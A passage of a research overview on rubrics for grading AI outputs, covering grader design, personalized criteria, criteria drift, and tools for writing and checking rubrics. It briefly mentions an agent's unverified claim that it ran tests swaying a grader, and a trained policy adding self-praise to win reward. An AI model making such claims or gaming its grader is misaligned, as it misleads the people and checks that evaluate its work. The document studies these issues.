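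The developer chooses the grading model, often a cheaper one than the agent uses, but a weak grader may give undeserved credit. LangChain's grader also receives the transcript of the agent's work, while Anthropic's receives only the result and the rubric. An agent's confident claim that it has run the tests could therefore influence LangChain's grader.

Developers can give this grader tools for running tests or reading files; otherwise it relies on the transcript alone. One of LangChain's examples asks for a haiku with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and a syllable-counting tool would make the grader's verdict more reliable.

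### Criteria for a particular user

Several projects tailor criteria to the user as well as the prompt. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that reads a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want in the current situation, and writes weighted criteria for judging the answers. A fixed profile would miss that the same person may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation.

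The 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM picked the answer the user preferred 72.7% of the time on one dataset and 65.3% on another. An ordinary reward model trained on data from the same population got 67.2% and 63.3%. Averaging scores from 16 sets of criteria for the user and 8 from similar users raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%. With only the 8 from similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, so other people's criteria worked less well than the user's own.

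Turning a user's history into criteria seems to work better than giving the reward model the history itself. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that met a user's particular needs with answers that ignored them. Adding raw histories made reward models less accurate. When a separate model first converted each history into criteria for the current question, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than they had been without the history.

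Other systems learn criteria that apply to all of a user's prompts. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a rubric from a person's past writing. In the strictest setting, it keeps a criterion only if every sample examined meets it, which removes features specific to a single task. Many users may need few changes to a common rubric. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) learns what an assistant should remember about each of 20 personas. The rubric for one persona with stable preferences kept most of the universal criteria.

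Personal criteria can guide revision too. *PREFINE* (2025) has a simulated user write three to five criteria for a story, then critique drafts against them. Personal criteria can also serve as a training reward, but this doesn't by itself let the user adjust them when using the model. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026), a judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on every need specific to the user, and the average becomes the policy's reward. The trained policy searches the user's history for relevant information, but the user gets no list of criteria to correct.

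The criteria a system infers about a user's tastes work as a control only if the user can see and change them. Otherwise, if the system misreads those tastes, the user can only hope that later choices will correct the mistake.

### Compared with a slider

A slider for a fixed quality, such as formality, is a useful comparison. The table is based on a slider that adds a short instruction to each prompt.

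| Control | What it can express | Does it carry over to the next prompt? | How predictable is it? | Extra cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | More or less of one quality | Yes | The order of levels is more reliable than the exact level | A short instruction |
| Policy trained on criteria | Styles from training, and perhaps others | Yes, while the instruction stays in place | About four in five answers reached one of three levels | A short instruction |
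| Selection by rubric | Anything the judge can check and the model sometimes does | Only if the criteria still apply | Improves with more answers, but fails on ties | Several answers and their grading |
| Grading and revising | Detailed requirements, including facts and sources | Only if the developer reuses a suitable rubric | Has a clear stopping rule, but the grader can be wrong | Repeated drafts and grading |

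Gallego's instructions are in effect a slider with three stops, so the evidence on predictability for the first two rows is the same.

Written criteria can express requirements that a slider can't, such as "cite the annual report", but they don't always add much. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model different kinds of information about a user and had it predict which answer the user would prefer. It was right 62.4% of the time with no information, 63.6% with the user's weights for fixed qualities such as fluency and creativity, and 64.2% with the user's written requests. The difference between weights and requests is too small to favor either. Accuracy was 66.2% when o3 had both, plus an inferred description of the user, so a product might benefit from offering both sliders and written criteria.

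A slider setting is easy to reuse across prompts because the quality it controls applies to all of them. A rubric can also be reused if its criteria fit a type of task. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent builds a financial model of the retailer Costco. None of the rubric's criteria mentions Costco, so a developer could store the file and use it for another company. But the charging brief's criterion on demand charges would be useless for almost any other report.

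Revision takes much more computation per use than a slider. In the charging example, the agent made 18 searches or page visits for the first draft and 13 more for the two revisions, and the graders also had to check the cited pages in each round. Anthropic reports the grader's token use after each round, so developers can track it. Nowicki and Bhat warn that if the grader keeps finding the same kind of fault until the limit is reached, the developer is paying for revisions that make no progress.

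Outcomes and LangChain's component are available now, but only to software developers. Gallego has released the trained models, data and code, so developers who run open models can use those too. Ordinary users mostly benefit indirectly, through products such as Spiral, a writing tool that uses Outcomes to grade drafts against its publisher's editorial principles and the user's own voice, and returns only those that pass. *iRULER* (2026), a research tool, gives writers more direct control by letting them define and refine the criteria that guide a revision. In an ordinary chat, a user can type criteria into the prompt, but then only the model that writes the answer checks whether the answer meets them.

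## Can people write, check and correct these criteria?

People can usually say what is wrong with an answer they have read, but they find it much harder to list in advance everything a good answer needs. This matters for tools such as Outcomes, where a developer writes the rubric before the agent starts work, and for training, where most rubrics are finished before the policy has written anything.

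### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nine practitioners who used language models in commercial products tried a tool called EvalGen. They started from a prompt for extracting named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets, and had to build automatic yes/no checks for the results. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, delete or add to. While EvalGen wrote several versions of each check, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the versions that best matched their marks.

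Participants usually removed some of the suggested criteria and added one or two of their own, but eight of the nine were pleased with the suggestions. Grading was difficult because participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but also had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes to the criteria "criteria drift".

Drift took two forms, and five participants showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs if most entities were proper nouns.

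Adding a criterion fixes an omission, but interpreting an existing one more loosely may only lower the standard to match what the model already does. In training, that would raise the reward without improving the answers.

Drift is a problem for any rubric fixed before its author has seen answers, because the author can cover only the faults they anticipate. A policy also keeps producing new faults during training, such as the self-praise that He and colleagues saw at Meta. Online Rubrics Elicitation therefore adds criteria during training, but a model rather than a person reads the answers and decides what to add.

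The sessions lasted at most 75 minutes, so the participants' criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare this to the way judges keep refining a standard as new cases arrive.

People can also agree on a criterion's wording without agreeing on its meaning. All nine participants wanted the output to contain no entities with hashtags. One meant that "Nike" should not be extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the symbol, so it matched only the second reading. At the end, four of the nine agreed that the finished checks matched their grades, four disagreed and one was neutral.

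### Learning or overfitting?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts, lay users and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The ten lay users had received help from a dietitian or a tutor, and the five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each person and model wrote criteria for three prompts, first from the prompt alone and then again after reading three answers to it.

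One prompt asked about a breakfast cereal. The criteria below are paraphrased.

| Source | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Dietitian | Recommends cereals with under 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% each of fiber and protein |
| Lay user | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts |
| Model | Assesses the added sugar in detail and explains its possible impact |

The dietitian's criterion contains thresholds that a judge can check. The lay user's criterion describes what the answer should show, and the model's mostly restates the task. Szymanski and colleagues deliberately gave the models minimal instructions, so fuller instructions or better models might narrow the gap.

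After reading answers, the experts and lay users added criteria for errors and gaps, while the models mostly described features the answers already had. Sometimes the models' additions contradicted the experts'. One model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, but a dietitian wanted that term left out. For a student who needed a hint, a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps, but a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step.

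Reading answers also changed what the experts focused on. On the nutrition prompts, the dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 each afterward. Criteria that required follow-up questions to the user fell from 2.6 to 0.6. All three groups converged on features visible in the answers, such as headings and an encouraging tone.

Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the drift is real learning and how much is overfitting, in which people tailor their criteria to the answers they see. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any answers and review the answers afterward if the budget allows. They did not test this workflow, or whether criteria from either stage led to more reliable judgments. A useful test would check whether criteria written after seeing answers still separate good answers from bad ones in a fresh set.

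Two larger studies suggest that people's standards can change even when the material stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It used only models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

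Voters did not judge more harshly after seeing a strong model in the previous comparison, so this drift doesn't look like a reaction to the last few answers. Chen and colleagues think voters' standards follow the general progress of AI. Arena voters had no written criteria, so the result concerns how good an answer must be to pass, not which criteria belong in a rubric. It still matters for rubrics because a yes/no verdict on a loosely worded criterion also depends on how strict the grader is.

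The second study found clearer evidence of inconsistent ratings than of drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, but individual ratings were only moderately consistent (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). Of the eight qualities they rated, clarity was the least repeatable, at 0.28, compared with 0.60 for originality. The importance they gave each quality stayed stable.

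Zhang and colleagues also used the first set of ratings to tune a system for selecting ideas. Its gains disappeared after they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That correction is uncertain, because the change could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to treat one round of ratings as a fixed standard.

Developers can measure such shifts by mixing a few unchanged answers into each round of human grading. In the Arena data, Chen and colleagues used other models' comparisons to estimate each month's shift, then subtracted it. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

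### Adjusting a criterion until the judge agrees

Another problem is that people who write criteria for a model judge can reach agreement with it by changing their own minds. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners at IBM wrote criteria for summaries of a news article, answers from a human resources chatbot and an invitation to an office party. They entered the verdicts they expected, ran the judge, read its explanations and revised until they were satisfied. Each participant did every task twice, once with the judge grading answers individually and once with it comparing pairs.

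With individual grading, participants most often made a criterion more specific (37% of changes) or switched to a different judge model (18%). Some instead changed their expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. One wrote that the judge had applied the participant's criterion more accurately than the participant had. The explanation may have pointed out something the participant overlooked, but explanations can also persuade people to accept a mistake, so agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the criterion works.

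Participants disagreed about what would make a party invitation inclusive. Some required it to mention many holidays, including Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others required it to mention no particular culture. A third interpretation was financial, with a $40 limit on gifts. An invitation that satisfied the first group would fail the second, and a judge told only to check for inclusiveness would have to choose between them.

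Ashktorab and colleagues warn that many criteria became too specific to use on other material. One criterion for a good summary required it to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, including the price and date. That would be useless for any other article, but a prompt-specific rubric needs that kind of detail. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against reusing such criteria than against writing them, though users who want this precision would have to write new criteria for each prompt.

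### Grading the rubric itself

*iRULER* helps users write better rubrics by grading the rubrics as well as the writing. A user fills in a table with criteria as rows and three to six levels of quality as columns. GPT-4.1 then uses a "rubric of rubrics" to score whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct, and the wording is descriptive. The user can click on a score to see why the rubric earned it and not a higher one, or request a rewrite that would reach a chosen level.

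In one experiment, 36 people each designed two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for students' public speaking. In another, 48 people revised essays using a ready-made rubric with four criteria. Both experiments compared iRULER with two simpler kinds of feedback: an overall score with a general comment, and a scored rubric without explanations. Participants who received either of the simpler kinds could ask a chatbot for suggestions.

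| Result | Score and comment | Scored rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score of the rubrics (out of 100) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Points gained by revising an essay | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Later gain in revising without AI | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Helpfulness for designing rubrics (−3 to 3) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Helpfulness for revising essays (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The third row shows how much more participants improved an essay after the session than before it, working without AI both times. In the second row, iRULER's lead over the scored rubric was not statistically significant, but it was significant when a judge without the rubric scored the essays (26.7 against 19.2).

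The essay results are more reliable than the rubric results, because two English tutors graded 96 of the essays and agreed closely with the model's total scores, while no expert graded the rubrics. GPT-4.1 both scored the rubrics and suggested rewrites that users could adopt with one click, so part of the 86.3 may reflect the model's bias toward its own wording. The score also measures only whether a rubric is well constructed, so it doesn't show whether the rubric helps a judge pick better answers.

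Participants felt more confident designing rubrics with iRULER than with either alternative. But neither experiment found a significant difference in their sense of control, which is disappointing for a tool meant to let users control the criteria.

Six other people each wrote a rubric, used it on a piece of writing and then revised both, averaging 1.9 rounds of revision. Using the rubrics exposed faults that the writers had missed. One person found that a criterion for organization also led to grammar corrections and decided to narrow it. Another valued seeing the flaws immediately but found it overwhelming to evaluate the rubric and the essay at the same time.

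### What a user could judge in one rubric

Generated training rubrics are harder to review than the ones in these experiments. They can have more than 20 criteria, which change with every prompt and are often technical. Participants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues spent about 25 minutes on each prompt, which few people would do for an ordinary question.

Suppose a patient's relative, with no medical training, saw the rubric for the bicarbonate question.

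| Criterion | What the relative could judge | What requires medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Whether to include a formula | Whether 0.3 is the right factor |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Whether to ask for a specific figure | Whether the dose is safe, and which other doses should pass |
| Explains the partial correction | Whether the explanation is wanted and understandable | Whether it is true |
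| Shows the calculation | The arithmetic: 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | Whether the calculation suits this patient |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Whether the numbers match the question | Which blood values matter |
| Notes that −40 means severe acidosis | Whether the remark is useful | Whether it is true |
| Gives only the full dose (pitfall) | Very little | How dangerous overcorrection would be |

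The relative could sensibly decide what the answer should include and how much it should explain. But they are least able to check the most important criterion, the dose, which a doctor could verify.

The weights are hard to set, even for someone who understands the medicine. With the training weights, an answer that recommends 400 mEq and meets every other criterion scores 4.3 points, while the safe answer without a calculation scores 2.6. A user who noticed this might double the weight of the dose criterion from 1.0 to 2.0, but the safe answer would then score 3.6, still below 4.3. The weight would have to exceed 2.7 to reverse the order, and the list of criteria doesn't show this. Users would need to see how a change affects the ranking of actual answers.

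Omissions are even harder to notice. No criterion in this rubric requires a repeat blood test before the patient gets more bicarbonate. A doctor might think of that, but a relative reading the seven items would have no reason to. RubricBench found that models often leave out the decisive criterion, so a user may not be able to find a generated rubric's most important fault by reading it. EvalGen's participants found missing criteria by reading bad outputs, which suggests that reviewers should see some answers alongside the rubric.

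### Asking less of the user

Users might have less work if they chose a few stable settings, such as the reader's expertise or the amount of explanation, and a model generated detailed criteria to fit them. The relative could choose "no medical background" once, and later rubrics would require plain language. None of these studies tested this design, but Zhang and colleagues found some indirect support for it: researchers' priorities among broad qualities were more stable than their individual ratings. However, as the party invitations show, a setting labeled "inclusive" would need a definition, and users would still have to trust the generated criteria for each prompt.

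Another suggestion is to show only the criteria that separate the candidate answers. The safe answer and the complete one differ on four of the seven criteria, and all four concern the calculation or the patient's data. The relative could easily decide whether to include that material. The complete answer and the one recommending 400 mEq differ only on the dose, so the relative would see the crucial difference but be unable to judge it. Showing only the differences would also hide any fault that all the answers share.

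EvalAssist's comparison of grading methods is related, but participants compared whole answers under one criterion, so it does not test this design. Seven of the 15 participants preferred individual grading, four preferred comparisons, and the rest said it depended on the task. Participants found the judge's explanations more helpful with individual grading, though the interface also made them easier to see. The stable rankings on Chatbot Arena give some support to comparisons, at least for people who can tell which answer is better.

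A system could also ask the user wherever the rubric depends on a guess. Asking "Should the invitation name particular holidays?" would settle the main disagreement in EvalAssist, and a similar question would settle whether to extract "Nike" from a hashtag. Before writing criteria about the arithmetic for the savings question in RubricBench, the system could ask whether the user wants an example at an assumed interest rate.

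*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) ran a similar test with instructions rather than rubrics. Sixteen university students familiar with AI wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments. In one condition, the system generated borderline comments and showed how the model had classified them. When a student marked a decision as wrong, the system asked why, offered possible reasons, generated similar comments for the student to label and suggested a revised instruction. In the other condition, the students wrote their own test comments and edited the instruction without help.

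The students spent up to ten minutes on each condition, then labeled 20 real comments. The model's decisions matched their labels better with the generated cases (F1 score of 0.69, against 0.56). The final instructions also included concrete examples more often (9 of 16, against 2).

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the questions, because the system also helped write the instructions. Lee and Kahng separated some of the steps in a simulation with scripted users. One round of revision raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.43 without the reasons and similar comments, and to 0.50 with them. But the scripted users had fixed rules and always knew the right answer, whereas the students found borderline comments difficult, partly because they could mark a decision only as correct or incorrect. Questions about a rubric would also need an "I don't know" option, so that a relative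 who doesn't know whether 150 mEq is the right dose can say so.
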